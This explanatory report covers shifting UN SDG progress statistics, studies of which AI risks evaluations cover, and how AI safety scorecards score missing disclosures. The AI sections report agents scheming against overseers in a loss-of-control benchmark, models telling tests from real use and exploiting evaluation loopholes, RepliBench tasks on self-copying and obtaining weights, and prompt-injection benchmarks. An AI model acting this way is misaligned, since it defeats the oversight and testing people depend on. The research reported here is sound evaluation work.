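The targets have kept the same names from year to year, but the UN has not always judged them on the same statistics. Target 1.a includes making sure that governments have enough resources to end poverty. For this target, *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2025 Technical Note for Progress Assessment* (UN Statistics Division, 2025) uses the shares of government spending that go to health and to social protection. *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026 Technical Note for Progress Assessment* (UN Statistics Division, 2026) uses only the share that goes to education. If the two years' assessments of target 1.a differ, the only reason may be that governments fund education differently from health and social protection.

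The measures for target 3.8, on universal health coverage, changed less completely. In 2025 the UN counted families who spent more than 10 per cent of their household budget on health and, separately, those who spent more than 25 per cent. In 2026 it kept the first measure but replaced the second with families whose health spending was above 40 per cent of what they had left after necessities. It also adopted a new method for the index of health services. These changes make it harder to tell what happened between the two editions, though they may well be improvements. The 40 per cent measure, for instance, should be better at finding poor families for whom even a small bill causes severe hardship.

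The UN also judges more targets each year. The 2026 list includes series for target 3.d, on readiness for health emergencies, and target 4.6, on adult literacy, neither of which had one in 2025. This matters because the headline changes so little from year to year. It rose from 35 per cent of 137 targets in 2025, or 48 targets, to 36 per cent of 139 in 2026, or 50 targets. Adding two targets that were doing well, with every other verdict unchanged, would have produced the same rise.

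That probably isn't what happened, because the share in regression also fell, from 18 to 15 per cent. Some verdicts must have changed, but the headline doesn't show whether this was due to changes in the world or in the statistics. The UN could settle this by recalculating last year's verdicts with this year's series and publishing both sets, as the SDSN has begun to do for its country rankings.

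### "36 per cent on track"

The UN's headline figure combined two classes of targets, and some journalists reported it as if it covered only the first. News On AIR, India's public radio news service, published *Only 36% of global SDG targets on track, says UN report* (2026) the day after the launch. The share on track is 15 per cent, or 21 of the 139 targets, so the headline overstates it by a factor of 2.4. The article also describes nearly half of the targets as "stalling", but the UN's figures show 32 per cent making marginal progress and only 17 per cent stagnating, so this error makes progress look worse than it is.

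The same thing happened the year before. Nastranis (2025), in *Progress on Global Development Goals Too Slow as 2030 Deadline Nears*, wrote that "only a third of global targets are on track" but gave the correct wording in the next paragraph.

The UN's press release, *For over a decade, the Sustainable Development Goals have delivered results* (2026), made the journalists' mistake easy to make. It uses the correct phrase, "on track or making moderate progress", but doesn't give the share on track by itself. A reporter on deadline would have had to open the full report to find it. The release does include the figure of 15 per cent, but as the share of targets that have gone backwards, which can only add to the confusion.

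Headline writers are likely to drop the qualification from a clumsy phrase. "Fifteen per cent on track, 21 per cent making moderate progress" is only a few words longer and much harder to shorten into something false. The UN could instead lead with "85 per cent of the targets we can judge will be missed at the present pace", which has no second category to leave out.

### Rival figures for 2026

Other organisations have published their own counts. The SDSN's chapter by Fuller and colleagues puts 16.5 per cent of targets on track worldwide, and the summary of the SDSN's *Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026) gives this as 16 per cent. The UN's Economic and Social Commission for Asia and the Pacific (ESCAP) warns that its region will miss 103 of 117 measurable targets, in a press release carried by Scoop as *88% Of Sustainable Development Targets Will Not Be Met* (2026). The UN's Economic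 Commission for Europe (UNECE), which covers Europe, North America and Central Asia, has its region on track for 19 of 127, according to the IISD (2026), a research institute that follows UN negotiations.

A warning about 88 per cent and a finding of 16 per cent sound quite different, but one counts failures and the other successes. The figures are close when put in the same form:

| Publisher | Area | Items judged | On track | Not on track |
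|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | World | 139 targets | 15% | 85% |
| SDSN | World | Its own indicators | 16.5% | 83.5% |
| ESCAP | Asia and the Pacific | 117 targets | 12% | 88% |
| UNECE | Europe, North America, Central Asia | 127 targets | 15% | 85% |
| UNECE | 17 countries in its aid programmes | 115 targets | 17% | 83% |

These five findings share data and methods, so they are not independent confirmations of the same result. ESCAP uses the same global indicators as the UN, the SDSN takes about two thirds of its data from international organisations, and all five findings rely on projecting past trends towards 2030. An error in a widely used series would affect several of the counts in the same direction.

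The figures also measure different things. The SDSN counts its own indicators and tests recent progress as well as the long-run trend. UNECE handles targets that set no number differently. According to Kunz (2026), who works at UNECE, the 2030 Agenda gives target values for only a little over a third of the indicators in UNECE's assessment. For the rest, UNECE uses the "champion area" approach, with the region's five best performers as the benchmark.

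This helps to explain how a group of mostly rich countries can have no more targets on track than the world as a whole. Kunz notes that the method often gives the UNECE region higher targets than other regions. Because the targets differ, the result does not show that Europe and North America are doing no better than everybody else. Even the 17 poorer countries in the table seem to be slightly ahead of the region they belong to, although they have fewer measurable targets.

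The middle classes are no easier to compare. For a target without a number, UNECE says that only "moderate acceleration" is needed if the region has reached at least two thirds of the benchmark pace. For a target with a number, the UN's "moderate progress" class begins at half of the required change. A region moving at 60 per cent of the required pace might therefore qualify for the UN's middle class but not for UNECE's.

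Kunz also shows how much the framing matters by pointing out that almost 80 per cent of UNECE's measurable targets are moving in the right direction. That figure combines the 19 targets that are on track with 82 that are moving too slowly. ESCAP could have made a similar claim, since only 18 of the 117 targets in its 2025 assessment had a negative trend, according to BusinessWorld's *Asia-Pacific SDG progress ‘stagnating’* (2025). A region can make progress in most areas and still fail to meet most targets, because the targets are very ambitious.

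The regional counts also provide a check on projections. In 2022 UNECE projected that its region would meet 26 targets by 2030, according to the United Nations (2025). That projection was 20 in 2024, 21 in 2025 and 19 in 2026. ESCAP's count fell from 16 in 2025 to 14 in 2026, with the same 117 targets measurable in both years. If past trends were a reliable guide to 2030, these numbers would not keep drifting down. The pandemic and the war in Ukraine are an obvious explanation, and no formula could have predicted them. But a projection that holds only if nothing goes wrong will be too optimistic on average, because some shock is likely in any fifteen-year period.

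The number of UNECE targets that need to reverse course grew from 15 in 2022 to 20 in 2025 and 26 in 2026. A rise of six in one year is surprisingly large. Some of those targets were probably progressing so slowly that one bad year or a data revision was enough to show them regressing.

### Which statements lasted

Statements about long-run direction have mostly held up. The extreme poverty rate fell on every poverty line the World Bank has used since 2007, and the share of people who are hungry fell between 1990 and 2010 under both the FAO's old method and its new one. The main exception is the *number* of hungry people. Population growth had nearly offset the fall in the share, so a change of method was enough to reverse the direction of the trend.

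Statements that the world would miss a target by a wide margin have held up even better. In 2010 the MDG targets for maternal and child mortality looked out of reach, and the world missed both. The 2026 figures support the same kind of statement about the SDGs. In every count in the table above, more than 80 per cent of items fall short, and only a very different formula would bring that share below half.

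Trends in access to services, and in some areas of health, are also fairly dependable. Fuller and colleagues find that the five indicators most on track are mobile broadband, internet use, access to electricity, births to teenagers and new HIV infections. The UN reports large improvements in several of these areas. Internet use rose from 40 to 74 per cent of the world's population between 2015 and 2025, and new HIV infections fell by 30 per cent between 2015 and 2024. Most of these figures rely partly on models, and later editions will no doubt revise them, but only an enormous revision would erase the rise of 34 percentage points in internet use.

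The exact levels reported in the headlines have not held up well. One revision raised the estimated number of poor people in the world by more than 400 million, and another lowered the estimated number of hungry people by 144 million. The share of targets on track is no more exact, as it rose by three percentage points during 2023. Each of the 139 targets is worth 0.7 points, so most yearly changes in the share amount to two or three targets changing category. Readers should therefore ignore a change of three points or less unless the producer has recalculated the earlier year with the same targets and series.

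## Measuring which AI risks have been evaluated

There is no agreed list of AI risks, so researchers who want to know how much has been tested must first choose one. Several groups have done so since 2025, and their results seem hard to reconcile. One study found that developers' reports contained nothing in two thirds of the places where an evaluation could appear, while another found dedicated tests for nine out of ten risks. Much of the difference comes from the groups counting different things.

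### How to make a coverage study

A coverage study is a large table with models, documents or tests down the side and categories of risk across the top. Filling it in takes five steps.

1. Choose the list of risk categories.
2. Choose the models, for example all major releases up to a certain date.
3. Choose the documents, which may be developers' own reports, academic papers, public leaderboards or the tests themselves.
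4. Code each document. This means reading it and deciding whether it covers each category and, in some studies, how thoroughly.
5. Count the filled cells.

The fullest study of developers' reports is by Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, who presented it at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They coded 186 reports that developers had published on releasing a model, and looked in each for seven kinds of social impact. That makes 1,302 cells, and their figures imply that 429 of them contain at least a mention of an evaluation. The same data can support very different headlines:

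| What counts as coverage | Result |
|---|---|
| Cells with at least a vague mention | 33% |
| The same, without the three least reported dimensions | 43% |
| Dimensions on which at least one developer has reported | 100% |
| Reports that mention anything about financial cost | 46% |
| Reports that give a concrete figure for financial cost | 8% at most |

The last two rows differ because of the coding rule. A report could earn one of the three points for financial cost just by naming the hardware, since a reader could estimate the cost from that. The 86 reports that earned any points averaged 1.16, so at most 14 of them earned two or more.

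The choice of models matters because each release counts equally, whether hardly anybody uses the model or hundreds of millions of people do. Five developers (OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Alibaba and Anthropic) supplied a third of the 186 reports. Reuel and colleagues also drew their list partly from leaderboards and existing transparency studies, which favour well-known models.

A study that reads only release reports can miss evaluations that developers publish later. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report and published fairness results a year and a half later. Such a study would record the model as untested for bias, which reflects what customers knew at the time but not what OpenAI eventually did.

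### What developers leave out of their reports

Reuel and colleagues took their seven dimensions from an earlier taxonomy of the social impacts of generative AI. They chose it because some alternatives were too detailed to apply to hundreds of documents, and others treated social impact as a single item or covered only a model's behaviour. Sensitive content includes hate speech and incitement to violence. Unequal performance means a model works worse for some groups, such as speakers of less common languages. Labour covers the pay and conditions of people who label training data and moderate content.

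A report scored 0 on a dimension if it had nothing, 1 for a vague statement such as "we check for bias", 2 for a concrete result, and 3 if a reader could also understand how the developer had obtained it. The last column below is calculated from their published averages:

| Dimension | Reports with nothing | Average score of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 1.5 |
| Privacy and data protection | 83% | 1.6 |
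| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 2.1 |
| Unequal performance | 65% | 2.0 |
| Environmental cost | 59% | 1.6 |
| Financial cost | 54% | 1.2 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1.8 |

Sixteen volunteers did the coding. To check it, pairs of them independently scored 390 items, including some from later sources. Their scores matched exactly on 85 per cent of the items and were within one point of each other on 96 per cent. This level of agreement is good enough for the table above, where the differences are large.

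An empty cell means that the developer published no evaluation. The coders had a rule for reports in which a developer stated that it had not carried out an evaluation, but none of the 186 reports contained such a statement. Readers therefore can't tell whether a developer skipped the evaluation or ran it without publishing the result.

Reporting has also become thinner. These yearly averages, on the same scale from 0 to 3, combine the quarterly figures that Reuel and colleagues published:

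| Year of release | Reports | Environmental cost | Bias | Sensitive content | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.42 |

The fall in environmental reporting is too large to be an artifact of coding. The fall in bias reporting is less certain because its average rose to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, the highest since early 2023, though only 11 models were released that quarter.

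Part of the overall decline could come from a change in who releases models. The 2022 figures rest on 17 reports, and academic and non-profit groups, which tend to say more about environmental impact, may have made up more of the field then. The SDG headline has the same problem when the UN changes the list of targets it assesses. The remedy in both cases is to follow the same group over time, and Reuel and colleagues still found a decline when they followed the same developers. Meta, for example, reported bias tests in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest release in the sample. Reuel and colleagues saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

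### Developers and outsiders

The study also covers 248 sources published after the models came out. Third parties wrote 211 of these, developers wrote 17 about their own models, and the other 20 cover tests that developers ran on both their own models and their rivals'. On average, third-party evaluations scored 2.64 out of 3 for detail and first-party reporting scored 0.77.

This contrast is too strong, because only the release reports' average includes zeros for omitted dimensions. A developer's release report gets a zero for every dimension it omits. The researchers found third-party papers by searching for each dimension by name, so a paper that doesn't discuss privacy doesn't appear under privacy. Without the zeros, the release reports average about 1.7, so they are still less detailed than the third-party work, but by one point instead of nearly two. The researchers also kept only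 peer-reviewed papers from their literature search, which probably raised the third-party average, since reviewers tend to insist on a description of the method.

Their statistical model, which adjusts for the developer, its country and the year, contains the same zeros. They write that the gap persists across all seven dimensions, but their results support this for only six, because they found no third-party results on labour to compare.

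That absence is more informative than the averages. Anyone with access to a model can ask it questions and count the biased answers, but an outsider can't learn from those answers how much electricity the developer used or what it paid the people who labelled the data. About half of third-party results concern sensitive content, so outsiders can fill some of the gaps developers leave, but they mostly add to the dimension developers already cover best.

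Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people to find out why. Five worked at companies, two at non-profits that build or evaluate models, two at universities and one at a civil society group. One company employee said evaluations tend to happen when they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. The same person said the company downplayed bias in the current political climate. Another employee thought companies had stopped reporting environmental impacts because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". By contrast, offensive output gets a lot of attention because it can embarrass a company's customers.

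These explanations are plausible, but the researchers interviewed only ten people, recruited through their own contacts, and seven were in the United States. The interviewers showed them charts of the decline before asking what had caused it, which encourages people to come up with a theory on the spot. The explanation for privacy and labour may be simpler, since one interviewee pointed out that good methods for measuring most of these impacts don't exist yet.

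### What the public benchmarks ask about

A researcher can also examine the tests themselves instead of developers' reports. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared six public benchmarks with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code, which accompanies the EU's AI Act, lists things that developers of the most powerful models should consider when they assess large-scale risks. The comparison used 22 categories from the code, of which 13 are capabilities (what a model can do) and 9 are propensities (what it tends to do).

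The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions, far too many to read, so the researchers had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, assign each one to any categories it fitted. They first compared its labels with those of human experts on 597 questions. On Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. Some of the counts were:

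| Category in the code | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Tendency to use capabilities harmfully | 1,857 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
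| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

Two more categories, colluding with other AI systems and coming into conflict with them, also had no questions.

Prandi and colleagues report that benchmarks devote an average of 61.6 per cent of their relevant questions to hallucination. The wording is slightly off, because their tables give 61.6 only if one divides by all the questions in each benchmark, relevant or not. The average gives each of the six benchmarks equal weight, so TruthfulQA, with 790 questions, counts as much as MMLU, a collection of exam questions with 115,700. Pooling all the questions gives 54 per cent. The percentages for all categories add up to well over 100 because a question can belong to several categories.

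The choice between pooling and averaging matters far more for the tendency to use capabilities harmfully, which is tested by 1 per cent of the pooled questions but 12 per cent on average. Nearly all of these questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by experts. The language model labelled 1,852 of them as testing for harmful use, 1,852 for hallucination and 1,855 for unreliability, so it probably gave all three labels to the same questions. A difficult academic question seems unlikely to reveal whether a model would do harm. The experts' sample included only 30 questions from this benchmark, so a systematic error there would barely have affected the overall agreement.

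The hallucination figure has a similar weakness. More than four fifths of the questions in that category come from MMLU, and the researchers acknowledge that a wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination. A student who gets the date of a battle wrong has made a mistake, but we wouldn't normally say she had hallucinated. The figure is 61.6 per cent mostly because exam questions have right answers, so it doesn't show that developers devote most of their safety work to hallucination.

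Finally, the researchers grouped the categories under the four large risks named in the code. The code doesn't assign categories to risks, so they had to do so themselves. They concluded that 88 per cent of the questions bear on harmful manipulation, but they had counted hallucination and bias as parts of manipulation. Questions that directly test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive make up 0.3 per cent of the total. They also concluded that 844 questions, or 0.4 per cent, bear on loss of control. Of these, 813 are about "misalignment with human intent", and the researchers report that most of those test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams.

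### What the zero for loss of control means

The zeros are probably right, since a multiple-choice exam can't show whether a model is able to copy itself to another computer. But they describe only six public benchmarks, and they result partly from which six were chosen. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks because they thought them less relevant to safety. The six also don't include SecureBio, a biosecurity test that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Prandi and colleagues' own survey of developers' documents.

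Developers also commission tests that never become public benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues mention METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that examine models for dangerous behaviour, but acknowledge that their study excludes such work, which is often confidential. Reuel and colleagues found reports from METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, but left them out because subjects such as biosecurity were not on their list of social impacts. Neither study counted the sources where tests for the most dangerous capabilities mostly appear, so someone who read both could wrongly conclude that hardly anybody runs such tests.

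Bench-2-CoP mainly concludes that public benchmarks alone can't show that a developer has met the code. That conclusion holds, and would hold even if the language model had mislabelled many questions. But the paper's claim that there are "no established methods" for detecting self-replication and automated AI research does not follow from six benchmarks.

A catalogue of tests for AI agents gives a very different picture. An agent is an AI system that can act, for example by running programs or sending emails, and Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, found 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026 that test whether agents behave safely. They sorted these into ten categories of risk, and a benchmark could have more than one main subject:

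| Risk | Benchmarks mainly about it |
|---|---|
| Several agents interacting | 9 |
| Corrupted or lost memory | 7 |
| Autonomy and loss of control | 6 |
| Privacy | 6 |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions in what an agent reads) | 5 |
| Misuse of tools | 5 |
| Obeying harmful requests | 4 |
| Pursuing goals in unacceptable ways | 4 |
| Damage to the agent's surroundings | 3 |
| Robustness | 0 |

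RepliBench, one of the six benchmarks on loss of control, has 86 tasks testing skills an AI system would need to copy itself, such as obtaining its own weights and renting computers. Others test whether models resist being shut down or secretly carry out sabotage. Prandi and colleagues found nothing on loss of control in the tests that developers quote most often, while Li and colleagues looked for every test they could find and counted six benchmarks, so the two results can both be correct.

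The catalogue has the opposite limitation, because it shows that a test exists but not which models anyone has run it on. RepliBench would count towards this table even if nobody had ever used it. Someone deciding whether to trust a particular model therefore can't learn from the table which risks that model has been tested for.

The zero for robustness also depends on the rule that a benchmark covers a risk only if that risk is one of its main aims. Seven benchmarks partly cover robustness, which includes whether an agent behaves the same way when a request is rephrased. If partial coverage counted, all ten risks would be covered. The first author did the initial coding alone, and the team then asked three language models to look for mistakes. The models suggested no change to 99.1 per cent of the cells. Li and colleagues rightly warn that this figure overstates the coding's reliability,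 because the models could see the existing answers and may have been biased towards agreeing with them.

### Why a covered category may still be poorly measured

A coverage figure counts a superficial test the same as a good one. The verdict on SDG target 8.9, on sustainable tourism, is based on figures that don't measure sustainability, and many AI evaluations have a similar fault.

Several tests in a category can all examine the same small part of it. The three benchmarks on damage to an agent's surroundings all concern robots in simulated homes, so none covers an agent that wrecks a company's computer network. The benchmarks on memory mostly deal with attackers who plant false information. None tests what happens when an agent runs out of room for its history, summarises it and loses the instruction to ask before acting, although Li and colleagues cite real incidents of this kind. Of the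 40 benchmarks, 34 run in simplified artificial environments and one uses live systems.

Other tests have too few tasks. Li and colleagues gave twelve models 50 cases each from InjecAgent, a benchmark for prompt injection, and ten of the models resisted every attack. A model that resists all 50 attacks could still have a true failure rate of up to about 7 per cent.

InjecAgent also illustrates saturation, where nearly all models get the best possible score and the test can no longer distinguish between them. The researchers had already switched to its harder version because most models had a failure rate near zero on the ordinary one. Saturation can mean that the risk has shrunk, or merely that developers have learned to deal with these particular attacks. Scores can also improve because the questions have leaked into the training data. A model that has memorised the answers will do well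 on the test, but its score is weak evidence of how it handles new questions.

Sound tests of the same risk should at least roughly agree. Li and colleagues compared how four benchmarks ranked the models, using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. They got 0.10 and concluded that the choice of benchmark can lead to contradictory conclusions about safety. Some disagreement is expected because the four benchmarks test three different risks, and a model can be good at refusing to help criminals but bad at spotting hidden instructions. But InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test prompt injection, and for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, none of the attacks on InjecAgent succeeded while all of those on AgentDojo did.

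This result may be an error. The three models with the worst AgentDojo scores are among the best at refusing harmful requests, while Grok 4.20, which is the worst at refusing them and at respecting ethical and legal limits, has the best AgentDojo score. Reading the AgentDojo scale backwards would produce this pattern. W, recalculated from the published scores, is about 0.2, but it rises to nearly 0.6 if the AgentDojo column is reversed. Li and colleagues suggest instead that very capable models follow all instructions, including planted ones, and they point out that the results are consistent across most of AgentDojo's settings, but a reversed scale would give equally consistent results. Until somebody checks the raw results, the comparison is weak evidence that the benchmarks contradict each other.

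Most safety tests also measure a proxy. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 per cent rely mainly or entirely on a pass rate, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. To estimate harm from that share, one also needs to know at least how often people make such requests and how bad the consequences are.

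They illustrate the first part by multiplying the share of each type of request that a model does not refuse by how common that type is in a collection of real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 84.8 per cent of those for sexual content, but requests for sexual content were more than a hundred times as common. By their formula, the model would wrongly answer a request about self-harm about once in 90,000 queries of all kinds, and a request for sexual content about once in 110. (Their table has a lower rate for sexual content, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) This calculation still ignores severity, and one bad answer about self-harm may matter more than many about sex. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between more and less serious harm, and only 14 of those justify the distinction in a principled way.

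A useless model can also get a high pass rate. Of the 40 agent benchmarks, 24 measure only safety, so an agent that refused to do anything would get full marks on them.

Most benchmark designers don't warn readers about such limits. Yu and colleagues found that 72 of the 210 benchmarks, or 34 per cent, state explicitly which risks they leave out. They classified 170 benchmarks, or 81 per cent, as testing only for known risks with prepared questions. Another 33 search for new examples of risks that people already expect, and only two look for problems that nobody had foreseen. Every study in this section is limited in a similar way, because a list of categories can contain only risks that somebody has already thought of. A developer could test every category on the list and still miss an important failure.

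Even a test on the right subject can give results that depend on small details. In one loss-of-control benchmark that Li and colleagues describe, agents schemed against their overseers in 59 per cent of cases, but removing one tool reduced this to 3 per cent. A coverage table would list scheming as evaluated for either version.

The hardest problem is that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't help, because the model can recognise those too. The school registers in Sandefur and Glassman's study had a similar problem, because the people who supplied the numbers gained from the result.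 Those numbers could be checked against household surveys, but there is no equivalent check for AI evaluations.

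## How AI safety scorecards treat missing evidence

A coverage study can leave a cell empty, but anyone who gives a company, country or model a single score has to decide how to count that cell. AI scorecards use most of the available options. A blank can make a company lose the full point, leave a government's score unchanged, or be filled with the average value of its neighbours.

### Expert grades for companies

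The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence until 3 June from company documents, research papers, benchmarks, news reports and its own survey of the companies. Seven outside experts graded the companies, though not every expert graded every domain. The institute converts the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averages them within each domain, then averages the six domain scores.

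The methodology sets no fixed weights within a domain and gives no general rule for missing evidence. Each expert therefore decides how much a company's silence should count, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential.

The scores below come from this edition and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025):

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
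|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | No |

All five companies that answered scored higher than all four that didn't. Z.ai and Alibaba, one from each group, scored almost the same, but the companies that answered averaged 1.83 and the others 0.58. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it. But answering also raises a company's score directly, because it is one of the 37 indicators and the experts use the answers as evidence for others. Sixteen of the questions are about whistleblowing, as are three of the four governance indicators.

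xAI did not answer in 2026, for the first time since the first edition. Its grade fell from D to F on governance and from C to D on information sharing, while its other four grades fell slightly or not at all. That is what one would expect if silence were costly. It is only suggestive, though, because DeepSeek's overall score fell slightly further than xAI's, and xAI's conduct may have become worse too.

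Missing disclosures should affect grades least in the current harms domain, since four of its nine indicators are benchmarks from outside researchers. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C- there, while Meta got a D-. On risk assessment, which depends much more on what companies report about their own testing, Z.ai and Alibaba each got an F and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba may build reasonably well-behaved models but rarely test them for dangerous capabilities, or they may run the tests and say little about them. The Future of Life Institute admits that its evidence makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

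The institute gave the experts a summary of Chinese AI regulation, which partly substituted for missing documents when they graded Chinese companies. Z.ai and Alibaba got a D- for safety frameworks even though they have published none, and the institute explains that their ratings largely reflect the regulatory environment. This resembles imputation from a peer group, since the experts are inferring what a company does from the rules that apply to all companies in its country. The institute says the same about DeepSeek, which got an F, so the experts evidently didn't give every company the same credit for those rules.

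The institute also dropped an important subject, how well companies protect model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft, because companies rarely disclose this. Dropping it avoids giving nearly every company an uninformative F, but it also means the scorecard doesn't penalize companies for keeping their security secret.

### One point for each disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers model security and gives no point to a company that discloses nothing about it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources that went into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 the model itself, and 36 how people use it. The average score was 40.69. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney each got 14.

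An index of transparency should score silence as zero, because it is meant to detect silence. But a reader who treats the result as a measure of responsible conduct will make mistakes. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used for training, and how much carbon it had emitted. In 2025 it disclosed none of these. Zeros on those indicators would reflect the missing disclosures, not the amount of energy the company used or carbon it emitted.

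Some indicators combine doing something with reporting it. One measures whether the developer both evaluates a model's risks before release and publishes the results at release. Another measures whether the developer tests for and discloses how far the training data overlap with the test questions. No company adequately discloses this overlap, so they all score zero, but these scores don't show how many companies have measured it.

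A zero on the index can often mean "not reported". For the 2023 edition, the team used only what companies had already published, and the average score was 37. For the 2024 edition, seven months later, it kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports. The average score rose to 58, and companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Several revealed how much computing power they had already used to train their models.

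Several companies clarified that they used no human labour to create training data, and the team counted this as new information too. This rule is sensible because it gives companies a reason to say "we don't do this" instead of leaving the reader to guess.

A company's score also depends on how much effort it puts into the index. In 2025 the team gathered the information itself for six companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. These six scored about 25 on average, against about 54 for the seven that prepared their own reports, as calculated from the group averages in Wan and colleagues. The gap is partly due to IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses and have the three highest scores. The other four companies that prepared their own reports averaged about 36.

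This complicates the claim that transparency got worse between 2024 and 2025. *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, a summary by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40 and Meta's from 60 to 31, but adds that the criteria changed. The index's home page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that the team made several indicators harder to satisfy. Mistral, which lost 37 points, had submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025. Anthropic also stopped submitting one but lost only 5 points, so a missing report doesn't always lead to a large drop. Some companies clearly did disclose less, as the AI21 example shows, but the size of the overall fall is uncertain because the team hasn't rescored the 2024 reports on the new indicators.

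### When silence deserves a zero

There is a good argument for assuming the worst about a company that doesn't report its results. If readers give no credit for missing results, every company with respectable ones gains by reporting them. The companies that still haven't reported then look worse, which gives the best of them a reason to report too. In theory this continues until only the worst performers report nothing, and readers are then right to assume the worst about them.

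The argument for scoring missing evidence as zero holds only if companies can prove what they claim and have no good reason for secrecy, and neither is always true. The Future of Life Institute can't independently verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are truthful, so a company can earn credit for an unchecked claim. A developer may also withhold its results on biological weapons because they could help an attacker. A zero would give that developer the same score as one that had never run the tests.

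Whether missing evidence shows inaction depends on whether the act is public by nature. Half of the institute's ten information-sharing indicators cover public acts, such as signing the European Union's code of practice or endorsing a statement against building superintelligence. If a company's name isn't on the list of signatories, it hasn't signed. But an internal safety test leaves no public trace unless the company publishes one, so a score that counts missing evidence of such tests as zero is at best a minimum for what the company has done.

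### Three treatments in one index

Countries can be silent too. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, rate 135 countries and territories on 38 indicators of how responsibly they govern AI. Researchers in each country searched for laws, policies and programmes, and 15 of the indicators come from existing datasets on matters such as cybersecurity and labour rights. The index treats missing evidence in three main ways:

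| What is missing | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Any AI policy framework on a subject | The framework part of the score is 0 |
| A figure in an existing dataset | An older figure from the same source or, failing that, usually the average of countries in the same region and income group |
| Any documented case of the government misusing AI | No penalty |

The last of these can favour governments whose misuse of AI goes undocumented. Governments that have used AI in unacceptable ways, such as social scoring or discriminatory public services, lose 4 per cent of their score for one documented case and up to 10 per cent for four or more. Suppose two governments each have a score of 50 and have each misused AI twice. In one country, journalists exposed both cases, so the government loses 7 per cent and falls to 46.5. The other country has no free press, so its cases go undocumented and its government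 keeps its 50. Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge that evidence may be scarce where civil society is weak or access to information is restricted, but they keep the penalty, which applies to 35 countries, because they think governments should answer for misuse as well as for laws. That is reasonable, but the absence of a penalty is very weak evidence of good behaviour.

The peer averages affect few countries, because the 15 datasets cover 96.4 per cent of the countries on average. A single gap can still affect a country's score. The labour rights dataset, for example, covers only 116 of the 135 countries. The index has five equally weighted areas, and existing datasets make up 30 per cent of each. Labour rights is one of two indicators taken from existing datasets in the area of labour and skills, so it is worth 3 points out of 100 (a fifth of 30, divided by two). If a country's peers average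 60 on this indicator, replacing their average with zero would lower the country's score by 1.8 points.

A statistical audit before publication tested the peer averages by replacing all of them with zeros. Most countries' ranks changed little, but Hong Kong, Oman and Ukraine moved by four or more places, and Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda by ten or more. For these two, the auditors warned that the method of filling gaps, rather than the countries' actual policies, may be influencing the results. Palestine lacked 8 of the 15 figures and Antigua and Barbuda lacked 5. Kosovo lacked 7 but moved fewer than four places, so counting the gaps isn't enough to judge how fragile a rank is.

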